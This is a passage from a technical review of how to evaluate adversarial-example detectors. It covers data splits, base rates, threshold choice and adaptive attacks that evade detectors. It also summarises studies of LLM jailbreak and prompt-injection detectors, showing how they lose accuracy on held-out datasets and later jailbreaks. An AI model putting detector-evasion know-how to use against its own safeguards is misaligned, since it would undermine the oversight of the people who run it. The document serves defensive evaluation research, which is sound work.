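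Detectors that take only the image as input are less affected by whether the classifier was trained on that image. But an attack that searches for the smallest successful change may need a larger one for an image the classifier has fitted closely, so even these detectors may train on adversarial examples that are easier to detect than those they meet in use.

### Four sets of images

Avoiding these problems requires four sets of source images with no overlap. The table shows one way to divide CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, beside the division Vashagh and Razavi-Far used for GraphRectify.

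| Purpose | Suggested division | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| Training the protected classifier | 50,000 | 42,000 (70%) |
| Training the detector | 4,000 | The same 42,000 |
| Choosing settings and the threshold | 2,000 | 6,000 (10%), with the threshold fixed at 0.5 |
| Final test | 4,000 | 12,000 (20%) |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the 10% set only to choose which saved version of each classifier and detector to keep. They made no choices using the test set, so their final scores are free of the bias that comes from selecting models on test data. But they trained the detectors on images that the classifiers had also been trained on, then tested them on new images.

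This may be one reason why a threshold of 0.5 seemed to suit GraphRectify poorly. Training also used ordinary PGD attacks, while testing used attacks that were designed to evade the detector as well, and that difference alone could have changed the scores.

Reserving separate images for the detector takes little training data from the classifier if the detector has few weights. SimCat did well on one attack with only fifty pairs, and a designer could spare fifty images from almost any dataset. A detector network with millions of weights needs far more, so its designer has to either train the classifier on fewer images or reuse the classifier's images for the detector.

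An operator who obtained the classifier from elsewhere may not know which images it was trained on. Newly collected images are the safest choice for the other three sets.

### Pairs or unrelated images?

A defender who has caught an attack but has no source images can train on unrelated benign images instead, as Moayeri and Feizi found with SimCat.

When source images are available, using them as the benign examples reduces the noise in a small training set and ensures that both classes show the same subjects. If only unrelated images are available, they should match the attacked ones in subject, size and file format as far as possible.

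Some training methods require pairs. *GraphRectify* adds a term to the loss that uses three versions of each image: the original x, a cropped or flipped copy x_aug, and an attacked copy x_adv. If z(x) is the detector's summary of an image, the term is

‖z(x) − z(x_aug)‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖z(x) − z(x_adv)‖)²

The first part keeps harmless changes from moving the summary. The second part is positive until the attack has moved the summary by a distance of at least 1. A designer can compute the first part for any benign image, but the second requires an attacked image and the original image it was made from.

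A designer can also combine the two approaches, using every available pair and adding unrelated benign images for variety.

### How many of each class?

Benign images are usually plentiful, but in the Gaussian model, adding unrelated benign images to a balanced training set can at most halve the noise. With 100 adversarial examples, increasing the number of benign images from 100 to 1,000 achieves 90% of that reduction. Reducing the noise much further requires more adversarial examples.

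A detector trained without weighting on classes of unequal size tends to favour the larger class. The designer can correct this by moving the threshold or by weighting each example in the loss. Fomin used a standard software library's weighting option, which sets each example's weight to the total number of examples divided by twice the number in its class. With 1,000 benign and 100 adversarial examples, each benign example has a weight of 0.55 and each adversarial example has a weight of 5.5.

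Discarding examples from the larger class is simpler but wastes data. Chen Ma and colleagues tried it on the ordinary network they compared with MetaAdvDet. The table gives the F1 scores on new attacks.

| Dataset | All data, one shot | Balanced, one shot | All data, five shots | Balanced, five shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.495 | 0.536 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.797 | 0.852 | 0.808 |
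| Fashion-MNIST | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.885 | 0.850 |

Balancing the classes helped slightly on CIFAR-10 and hurt on the other two datasets. It also removed most of the adversarial images, since the full training set had about eight for every benign image on CIFAR-10 and about six on MNIST. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of equal classes from that of less data. The improvement on CIFAR-10 may also come from the metric, since these F1 scores can rise when a network labels more images benign. A weighted loss would have balanced the classes without discarding images.

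The test set does not need equal numbers of adversarial and benign images, because the detection rate depends only on the adversarial images and the false-alarm rate only on the benign ones. It should contain as many benign images as the designer can spare, because it takes many to measure the very low false-alarm rate that an operator may want.

### Spending 100 labelled adversarial examples

Suppose a defender has 100 adversarial images from one new attack, each made from a different photograph, along with the sources and 10,000 other benign images. A single 80:20 split would leave only 20 adversarial images for testing, and the result would depend heavily on which 20 they were. A better plan is:

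1. Set aside 30 adversarial images, their sources and 5,000 other benign images as the final test set.
2. Divide the remaining 70 pairs into five groups of 14. Train on four groups and test on the fifth, until each group has served as the test.
3. Repeat step 2 with 20 different shuffles, average the results, and use them to choose the features and the penalty on large weights.
4. Train the detector on all 70 pairs and 3,000 of the other benign images.
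5. Set the threshold using the last 2,000 benign images.
6. Test the detector once on the final set.

Steps 2 and 3 are repeated grouped cross-validation. Repeating it averages out the effect of any one split, but the 20 shuffles all use the same images, so they are not 20 independent experiments.

The final set is necessary because choosing the best of many designs favours those that scored well by luck. Suppose 20 designs are all truly 80% accurate, and the designer tests each on 70 attacked and 70 benign images. Each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If the errors in these estimates were independent, the best design would appear to be about 86% accurate. In practice, the designer tests all the designs on the same images, so the errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller.

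With only 30 adversarial images in the final set, each one changes the detection rate by more than three percentage points. The defender could choose every setting in advance, using plentiful examples of older attacks, and then use all 100 images for cross-validation instead of reserving 30. Choosing settings would not inflate the result, because it would not involve these images. This works only if the defender does not change the design after seeing the scores, and if settings chosen on older attacks suit the new one.

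If the 100 images came from 20 photographs, with five versions of each, the defender should divide the photographs and set aside six of them.

### Holding out more than the source image

A grouped split tests whether a detector works on new pictures under the conditions it was trained for. *Don't Push the Button!* calls it "distribution leakage" when a split ignores differences between groups of data and so gives the model information it would not have in practice. To avoid this, the tester has to hold out whatever will be new to the detector in use.

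| Held out | Does the detector work on... | What to keep together |
|---|---|---|
| Source images | new pictures with a known attack? | All versions of a picture |
| Attack | an attack with no training examples? | Variants of the same attack |
| Classifier | attacks on a different classifier? | Copies and close variants of a network |
| Dataset | inputs collected elsewhere? | Datasets that share material |
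| Date | inputs that arrive later? | Everything after the cut-off date |

An evaluation can hold out both attacks and images. Chen Ma and colleagues did this by applying the training attacks to each dataset's training images and the test attacks to its test images. If a detector fails such a test, the cause may be the new attacks or the new images, so it helps to also report its score for known attacks on new images.

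Yang and colleagues trained the XGBoost version of FeatureLens on FGSM. Its accuracy fell from 99.75% on FGSM to an average of 92.4% on three other attacks and a mixture of all four attacks.

The choice of classifier to hold out also matters. Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved a detector from ResNet18 to other networks without adapting it. Its AUC was 0.444 on the similar ResNet34 and 0.141 on MobileNetV2, a different type of network. Testing within one family of networks could therefore overstate how well a detector transfers to a less similar classifier.

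### New datasets

The most detailed recent measurements of dataset hold-outs come from detectors of prompt attacks, which include jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a language model reads). Fomin trained a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide.

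He then held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. The combined AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, it was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower than in ordinary cross-validation. For individual datasets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower than on the official test sets.

The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both benign and malicious prompts, so datasets with only one class do not explain the whole difference.

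To find shortcuts, features that work only for certain datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full detector, w, with its weight after removing dataset i, w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. The feature's "retention" is the smallest value of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾/w across datasets. If a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.7 without one dataset and 0.1 without another, retention is 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13, and most of the feature's weight depended on the second dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

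Balancing the classes, reweighting examples and removing the directions that identify a dataset all failed to close the gap. Those directions partly overlap with the ones that identify attacks, so removing them also removes useful information.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the others lack, so holding out the dataset can also hold out the attack. The combined AUC also pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors. If one detector gives generally higher scores, the pooled AUC can fall even if that detector ranks the examples in its own dataset well.

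Holding out a dataset also requires checking for overlap with the others. Fomin merged Gandalf and Mosscap, two collections of attempts to extract a password from a language model, because they used identical system prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets before holding each one out. It also uses a single threshold for all datasets, set at a low false-alarm rate, to test whether both the ranking and the threshold transfer.

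An alternative that takes less compute is to divide the datasets once. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector trained on four sources and tested on five others. This requires only one round of training, but the result depends on which sources the researchers chose for training and which for testing.

### Later attacks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split their data between training and evaluation by date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

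They also retrained a detector every week, using its own predictions as labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. The method relies on jailbreaks changing gradually, since a detector that misses a completely new kind will label it benign and then be trained on that wrong label.

The rise to 5.5% may understate how often the detector would miss new jailbreaks. To simulate daily use, Piet and colleagues drew many of the examples from a website where users voted for jailbreaks, and sampled popular ones more often. A jailbreak from the first month could reappear in later months with a different harmful request attached. This is realistic, because people reuse popular attacks, but it means the later months mix familiar jailbreaks with new ones. Reporting the two groups separately would show how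 much of the rise comes from new attacks.

Held-out attacks can be older than the attacks used for training. The nine attacks used to train MetaAdvDet include one published in 2019, while the "new" attacks in its test include DeepFool, from 2016. Chen Ma and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, which suits a test of unfamiliar attacks. Testing whether a detector could have handled later attacks would require training it only on attacks published before a chosen date.

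## What do the reported scores mean in use?

Researchers usually test a detector on equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs, but in most systems attacks are rare. As a result, nearly all the inputs a detector flags in use can be benign, even if it was 98% accurate on a balanced test.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 98% of adversarial inputs and flags 2% of benign ones, and one input in a thousand is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs:

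- 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 98 of them;
- 99,900 are benign, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.

Only 98 of the 2,096 flags are correct, or about 4.7%. In general, if a share π of inputs is adversarial, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would increase precision only from 4.7% to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would increase it to about 50%.

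Accuracy hides this problem. On the same 100,000 inputs, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, compared with 98% for the one described above. F1 does fall when attacks are rare, from 0.98 on a balanced test to 0.09 here, but a published F1 applies only to the proportion of attacks in the test that produced it. Operators can use the detection and false-alarm rates to calculate precision for their own systems.

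A precision of 4.7% may be good enough if a slower, more accurate check follows, since the detector has cut the number of inputs that need checking from 100,000 to about 2,100. The same precision would be hard to accept if every flag turned off a vehicle's autonomous control.

### Detectors with the same AUC

AUC does not depend on the proportion of inputs that are attacks, but it weights all false-alarm rates equally, including those no operator would accept. In the invented example below, two detectors give benign images the same scores, spread evenly from 0 to 100, but score adversarial images differently.

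| Score | Benign images | Adversarial images, detector A | Adversarial images, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 80 to 99 | 19% | 3.8% | 95% |
| 99 to 100 | 1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Above 100 | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Detector A scores 80% of attacks higher than any benign image and cannot distinguish the rest from benign images. Detector B's scores for attacks are spread evenly between 80 and 100, but many benign images score just as high.

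Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.90 and are 90% accurate on a balanced test at their best thresholds. Detector B has the higher F1 at those thresholds, 0.91 compared with 0.89. But at a threshold of 99, which flags 1% of benign images, detector A catches 80.2% of attacks and detector B catches 5%.

Cheng and colleagues report AUCs of 0.949 on CIFAR-10, 0.897 on CIFAR-100 and 0.946 on SVHN for their benign-only detector. In the Gaussian model from earlier sections, these AUCs correspond to detection rates of about 49%, 30% and 48% at a 1% false alarm rate. The real rates could be much higher or lower, depending on the shape of the score distributions.

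The detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is more informative than AUC. The right false-alarm rate depends on how many flags the operator can review. If 100,000 inputs arrive each day and staff can review 100 flags, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.1%. AUC is still useful for checking whether a detector ranks inputs from a new attack above clean ones when the old threshold no longer suits that attack.

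### How much a small test can show

If a detector catches 18 of 20 adversarial images, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be 75%. The usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

A score of 18 out of 20 has a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. For 180 out of 200, the interval is 85% to 93%.

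Measuring false-alarm rates takes much larger tests because the rates of interest are so low. Suppose a detector flags none of 600 benign images. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.5%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, if one image in a thousand were an attack and the detector caught 98% of attacks, only about 16% of its flags would be correct. As a rule of thumb, zero false alarms in n benign images rules out rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign images without a false alarm.

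These calculations assume independent images, so several attacked versions of one photograph do not count as separate images.

### Repeating the draw

When the training set is tiny, a detector's score also depends on which few examples happened to be picked, so Moayeri and Feizi averaged their SimCat results over ten random draws.

In the Gaussian model, accuracy varies with the training examples drawn. With 50 features, Δ = 2 and five training examples of each class, accuracy averages 66%, with a standard deviation between draws of about four percentage points. With fifty examples of each class, the average is 79% and the standard deviation about one point. The differences between draws would remain even with an unlimited test set.

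Averaging ten draws reduces the standard error from four points to about 1.3, which makes it easier to compare two methods. But a defender who has caught five attacks has only one draw, and may end up with a detector that is 60% accurate or 72% accurate. The spread between draws is therefore worth publishing along with the average. Moayeri and Feizi's results table gives only averages.

### Choosing the threshold

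Trying many thresholds on the test set and reporting the best result makes a detector look better than it is. For example, a detector that assigns scores at random would have an accuracy of 50% on new images. With the best threshold for a test set of 20 adversarial and 20 benign images, its accuracy on that set averages about 59%. With 100 of each, it averages about 54%.

Choosing a detector's threshold on the test images can make its false-alarm rate look lower than it will be in use. If a tester sets the threshold just above the highest score among 100 benign test images, the measured rate is zero by construction. But a new benign image has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected rate in use is about 1%. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a 1% false-alarm rate would make more than nine out of ten flags wrong.

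The tester should set the threshold on separate clean images and then measure the false-alarm rate on the test set, because the measured rate may differ from the target. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) compared eight detectors on four datasets in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They set MagNet's thresholds for 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10, using clean images from the classifier's training data, but measured a rate of 0.8%. They set SFAD for 10%, but it flagged 16.4% of clean images on Tiny ImageNet.

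### Noisy, blurred and compressed images

Many harmless images are noisy, blurred or heavily compressed, and a detector that looks for unusual fine detail may flag them. For example, Cheng and colleagues' detector became worse at separating harmless from adversarial images when they added random noise to the harmless ones.

Aldahdooh and colleagues saw signs of this problem without adding any noise. One of their detectors, NSS, computes 18 statistics that describe how brightness varies across natural photographs. It flagged none of the clean MNIST digits, 0.5% of clean SVHN images and 6.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 21.8% of clean Tiny ImageNet images. They attributed the last figure to the dataset's many noisy images, and suggested adding noisy images labeled benign to the training data.

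Even a small share of degraded images can raise the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of ordinary photographs and 20% of heavily compressed ones. If 5% of incoming photographs are heavily compressed, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.5%, three times the rate on ordinary photographs.

To measure this, a tester can add several levels of noise, blur and JPEG compression to the benign test images and report the false-alarm rate for each without changing the threshold. One noise level should match the size of the attack's perturbation, as in the noisy images that Ma and colleagues used for training. The tester should separately count degraded images that the classifier gets wrong, as with other misclassified benign images.

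### What two recent detectors report

Yang and colleagues (2025) report accuracy, F1 and AUC for FeatureLens on balanced test sets. Their main text does not include detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate or tests on degraded benign images.

FeatureLens's best result is 99.85% accuracy, for the XGBoost version against PGD. If the data were split evenly into three parts, as the paper describes in one place, the test set had 1,000 images of each class and the detector made three mistakes. If all three were false alarms, the measured false alarm rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% interval reaching about 0.9%. At a rate of 0.9%, if one input in a thousand were an attack, only about one flag in ten would be correct. The test was too small to show whether FeatureLens would be precise enough when attacks are rare.

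*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, also on balanced sets. It compares an image's features with the average features of each class in two ways. One measure, KL divergence, is sensitive to small changes spread over many features, while the other counts the features that differ by an unusually large amount. KoALA flags the image if the two measures give different classes. Training uses only clean images.

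Li and Shoukry also publish the counts behind some of their scores, from which readers can estimate precision when attacks are rare. The table shows results against PGD with a budget of 2/255, using 5,000 clean images and 5,000 attacked ones from each dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Clean images counted as false positives | 260 (5.2%) | 2,206 (44.1%) |
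| Precision on the balanced test | 94% | 66% |
| Precision with one attack in a thousand | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that every false positive is a false alarm, but Li and Shoukry's false positives also include clean images that KoALA accepts and then misclassifies, so the real false-alarm rates may be lower. Their true positives also include attacked images that KoALA accepts and classifies correctly.

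These definitions suit a test of the whole system, but under them recall is not the share of attacks flagged. An extended version, KoALA⁺, has a recall of 97% on CIFAR-10 against this attack, but its detection rate is 71.3% in a separate comparison that counts only flagged images.

The paper's abstract also gives a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94 on Tiny ImageNet. In the results table, these figures belong to two different versions of the detector.

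KoALA made no errors on the 3,345 CIFAR-10 images that met the conditions of a theorem guaranteeing detection. One condition is that the true class is far enough from the class the attack produces. An operator does not know the true class of a new image, so they cannot tell whether the guarantee applies.

### Why rankings change

Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison shows how much a detector's rank depends on the test. The table gives average detection rates for five of the eight detectors, with false-alarm rates in brackets. White-box attacks use the protected classifier's gradients, while black-box attacks use only its outputs. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

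| Detector | MNIST, white-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 76.1% (1.2%) | 67.1% (10.0%) | 88.8% (7.1%) |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% (5.3%) | 43.9% (5.1%) | 47.9% (5.1%) |
| MagNet | 78.7% (0.2%) | 10.1% (0.8%) | 24.5% (0.8%) |
| SFAD | 90.0% (10.8%) | 51.7% (10.9%) | 93.0% (10.9%) |
| NIC | 99.8% (10.1%) | 78.7% (10.1%) | 58.2% (10.1%) |

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of colours. MagNet measures how accurately networks trained on clean images reconstruct the input. SFAD, an earlier design by Aldahdooh and colleagues, combines several measures of the classifier's confidence. NIC learns how activations normally behave from layer to layer.

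On CIFAR-10, NIC scored 27 points higher than SFAD on white-box attacks but 35 points lower on black-box attacks. Their false-alarm rates were nearly the same, so a difference in thresholds cannot explain the reversal.

The change in ranking between LID and feature squeezing is harder to interpret. Feature squeezing caught more attacks on MNIST and LID caught more on CIFAR-10, but in each case the detector that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms. LID also had an advantage because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it separately on each attack in the test, while feature squeezing used no adversarial examples.

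Detector rankings also depend on the metric. On MNIST, NIC had a much higher detection rate than MagNet. But if one input in a thousand were an attack, about 28% of the inputs MagNet flagged would be attacks, compared with 1% of those NIC flagged. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate.

The choice of attacks also affects the averages. MagNet's 10.1% detection rate on CIFAR-10 is an average over 18 white-box attacks, but three of them account for most of that figure: FGSM with a large budget (100%), DeepFool (57%) and an L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner (13%). For most of the others, MagNet's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate. Leaving out the large-budget FGSM attack would halve the average.

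LID's results on CIFAR-10 show why detection rates should be compared at a fixed false-alarm rate. Against PGD with a small L1 budget, LID flagged no images, attacked or clean. With twice the budget, it flagged 48% of attacked images and 25% of clean ones. The larger budget may have made the attack easier to recognise, or training may have produced a lower threshold. Detection rates for both budgets at a 1% false-alarm rate would distinguish these explanations.

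## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. A detector that catches nearly every attack aimed only at the classifier may catch almost no adaptive attacks.

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
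- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the designer trained it, but not its weights or exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the weights.

Most published detection scores are for zero-knowledge attackers. Testers usually try a perfect-knowledge attack as well, because a detector that withstands it should also withstand attackers who know less.

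### The joint objective

An ordinary attack raises the classifier's loss L while keeping the perturbation δ within the budget ε. An adaptive attack adds a term for the detector. If g(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that image x is adversarial, a designer can test the detector by searching for the δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) + α · ln(1 − g(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about the correct class y. The second is a penalty for a high detector score g, and it rises from about 0.01α when g is 0.01 to 4.6α when g is 0.99. If α is too small, the search finds images that fool the classifier but get flagged. If it is too large, the search finds images that pass the detector but are classified correctly.

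Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify with this objective and α = 1. Rojas subtracted α times the detector's anomaly score instead of using a logarithm. The detector in *USAD* (2026) compares a set of images with clean ones, so the attacker in the test chooses all the perturbations together to keep a single statistic low.

### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

Suppose a detector uses two features, a and b, and benign images lie near (0, 0). The classifier makes a mistake whenever a > 3. Ordinary attacks move images to around (4, 2), a distance of about 4.5, and the detector learns to flag any image closer to (4, 2) than to (0, 0), which means any image with 4a + 2b > 10.

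An adaptive attacker can move an image to (3.2, −1.5) instead. The classifier misclassifies it because its first coordinate is greater than 3, and the detector passes it because its score, 4 × 3.2 − 2 × 1.5 = 9.8, is below the detector's threshold. The image is 3.5 from the benign average, closer than in the ordinary attack.

Adding another ten thousand ordinary attacks to the training data would leave the boundary where it is, because they would fall around (4, 2). The detector has no training examples near (3.2, −1.5) because an attacker who ignores the detector has no reason to produce them.

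Adding adaptive examples helps in this case. If half the adversarial training images lie at each point, their average is (3.6, 0.25), and the new detector flags images for which 3.6a + 0.25b exceeds about 6.5. To fool both the classifier and the detector, the attacker would have to push b below −17, far outside the budget. The attacker has few alternatives with only two features, but a real image has thousands of pixels, so blocking one attack may leave many others available.

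### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in 2017. Six of them were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attack not designed to evade them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not tailored to it, but a tailored attack succeeded every time. The tailored images were on average only about 10% further from the originals than images made to fool an undefended classifier.

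Carlini and Wagner concluded that these detectors relied on traits of particular attacks, not of adversarial examples in general. They also found that the most obvious attack objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was. An unsuccessful adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the tester chose a poor objective.

### Retraining SimCat on adaptive attacks

Moayeri and Feizi tested SimCat, their linear detector on a frozen embedding, with an adaptive version of PGD on ImageNet photographs. They then retrained it on adaptive examples, starting with 25 attacked images for each of eight attacks, or 200 in all:

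1. Fit SimCat to the 200 attacked images and their sources.
2. Make a harmlessly altered copy of each source, to keep the two classes equal in size later.
3. Starting from each attacked image, search for a further perturbation that fools both the classifier and the current detector.
4. Fit a new detector to all 800 images: the sources, their copies, the original attacks and the adaptive attacks.
5. Move the current detector's weights ω part of the way towards the new ones: ω ← (ω + βω_new)/(1 + β).
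6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 20 rounds.

With β = 1, step 5 averages the old and new weights. Replacing the old weights completely in each round made the detector less robust than never retraining it. Each round's training set includes only the latest adaptive attacks, so complete replacement could leave the detector unable to catch earlier ones.

The whole procedure took about fifteen minutes because a linear detector is quick to fit. The table gives SimCat's accuracy on benign images and ordinary attacks, and the share of adaptively attacked images it still detected.

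| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Adaptive attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| SimCat | 73.2% | 39.3% |
| With altered copies of benign and attacked images, but no adaptive examples | 74.9% | 37.4% |
| Retrained on adaptive examples | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| Retrained on adaptive examples, with altered copies of the sources | 73.6% | 71.7% |

(The original table's caption describes the last column as the share of attacks that escape detection, but the paper treats higher values as better.)

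The second row shows that more variety in the ordinary training images did not help, whereas adaptive examples nearly doubled the detection rate. However, part of that gain could come from the detector flagging more images of every kind, including benign ones. Moayeri and Feizi do not report the false-alarm rate, and an ordinary accuracy of 73.6% on equal numbers of benign and attacked images allows any rate up to 53%.

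Their objective may also have made the attack too weak, because it rewards the attacker with −ln g instead of the ln(1 − g) used above. When the detector is 90% sure that an image is adversarial, −ln g pushes the detector's output down only a ninth as hard as ln(1 − g) does. Much of each update then goes toward fooling the classifier, which is already wrong about most of these images. A better-balanced attack might get below 39% on the original detector and below 72% on the retrained one.

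### GraphRectify under four attacks

GraphRectify transfers a detector from an old classifier to a new one. It was trained on ordinary PGD attacks and tested on four adaptive ones, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table compares its AUC with that of a similar detector trained from scratch.

| Adaptive attack | Steps | From scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
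| PGD | 20 | 0.810 | 0.874 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 0.835 | 0.885 |
| APGD style (PGD with adjustable step sizes) | 100 | 0.877 | 0.912 |

The hundred-step attack evaded the detector less well than the one-step attack, though it should have done at least as well. This may be because α stayed at 1 throughout. The longer attacks may have used their extra steps to make the classifier even more wrong, which raises the joint objective without making the image harder to detect.

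FGSM may also appear to evade the detector better because it fools the classifier less often. The AUC includes every attacked image, even those that the classifier still labels correctly, and these may look more like benign images. Across all four attacks, the classifier labeled 9% of attacked images correctly. If the other three attacks fooled it every time, it would have labeled 36% of FGSM images correctly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not give separate figures for each attack.

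The comparison between the two detectors may also be unfair. GraphRectify runs each image through both the old and new classifiers, so the image affects the detector's score by two routes. The paper describes the old classifier's outputs as "detached", meaning gradients do not pass back through them. It does not say whether the attacks restored this gradient. If they did not, their gradients omitted one of the two routes, and the attacks were weaker against GraphRectify than against the detector trained from scratch.

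Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that they tested only one type of budget and a fixed set of attacks, and they call for stronger adaptive attacks. Until someone runs those, the AUC of 0.877 is best read as an upper estimate of how well GraphRectify ranks adaptive attacks.

### The student–teacher detector

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Rojas tested his student–teacher detector against a 20-step adaptive attack, using 12 values of α from 0 to 10 instead of a single fixed value. The attack had an L∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. It counted as a success if it fooled the classifier and passed a detector set to a 10% false-alarm rate.

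The abstract describes the detector as the only one to remain robust on two of the four datasets, MNIST and SVHN. On MNIST, the attack failed against every detector tested, so the detector had an advantage only on SVHN. There, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against the students and almost always against LID, the Mahalanobis detector and ACGAN. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it usually succeeded against every detector tested.

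Rojas suggests that LID and the Mahalanobis score miss an attack if the classifier's features stay close to normal, while his detector can also respond to changes in the image itself. This could explain the SVHN result. But SVHN, like MNIST, consists of images of digits, and Carlini and Wagner warned that robustness on MNIST may not carry over to more varied images.

The 20% may also be too low. Trying all 12 values of α took about 100 seconds per image on one graphics card, and Rojas considered a longer search impractical, which is true for a researcher testing thousands of images. But an attacker who needs to get only one image past the detector could search a hundred times as long and finish in under three hours.

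### How much can a designer's own test show?

A successful adaptive attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failed attack may have missed one. Designers also have less incentive than an attacker to keep looking for weaknesses in their own detector, so their results are weak evidence of robustness until other researchers have attacked it.

Tramèr gives the example of a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues that missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST at a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. The attacks had an L2 budget of 8.9, much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could reliably identify as an attack. The low miss rate therefore shows that the attacks tested were far from the worst case.

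*Learning to Verify* recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that perturbations stay within the budget, and reporting how often the attack works. It also warns of gradient masking, in which a defence gives the attack misleading or useless gradients without being harder to fool. Signs of masking include a long attack that does worse than a short one, as in GraphRectify's results, and a larger budget that helps the attacker less than a smaller one.

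Several recent papers include adaptive tests, among them *USAD*, *GraphRectify* and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. But many of the highest recent scores are for non-adaptive attacks, including the scores given earlier for FeatureLens and for the CLIP-based detectors by Zhang and colleagues and by Krakover and colleagues. *Shapes are not enough* tested its particle-physics detector on attacks generated in other training runs, so the attacks were not tailored to that detector.

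### Tramèr's theorem as a check on published claims

Readers can use Tramèr's theorem to check a robustness claim without running an attack. Tramèr proved that one can turn a classifier and detector that are together robust at distance ε into an ordinary, though impractically slow, classifier that is robust at ε/2. The new classifier is robust on at least as many source images as the original system.

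A similar halving occurs with error-correcting codes, where correction works over half the distance that detection does. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

To apply the theorem to a published detector, Tramèr needs its robust accuracy, the share of images on which the whole system is robust. He estimates it from the reported error rates:

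robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

On CIFAR-10, for example, Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a false-alarm rate of up to 20% and missed up to 19% of attacks, and the classifier's error rate was 5%. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. By the theorem, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2 should be possible, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

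The table gives his figures for some detectors described earlier.

| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
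| Last principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

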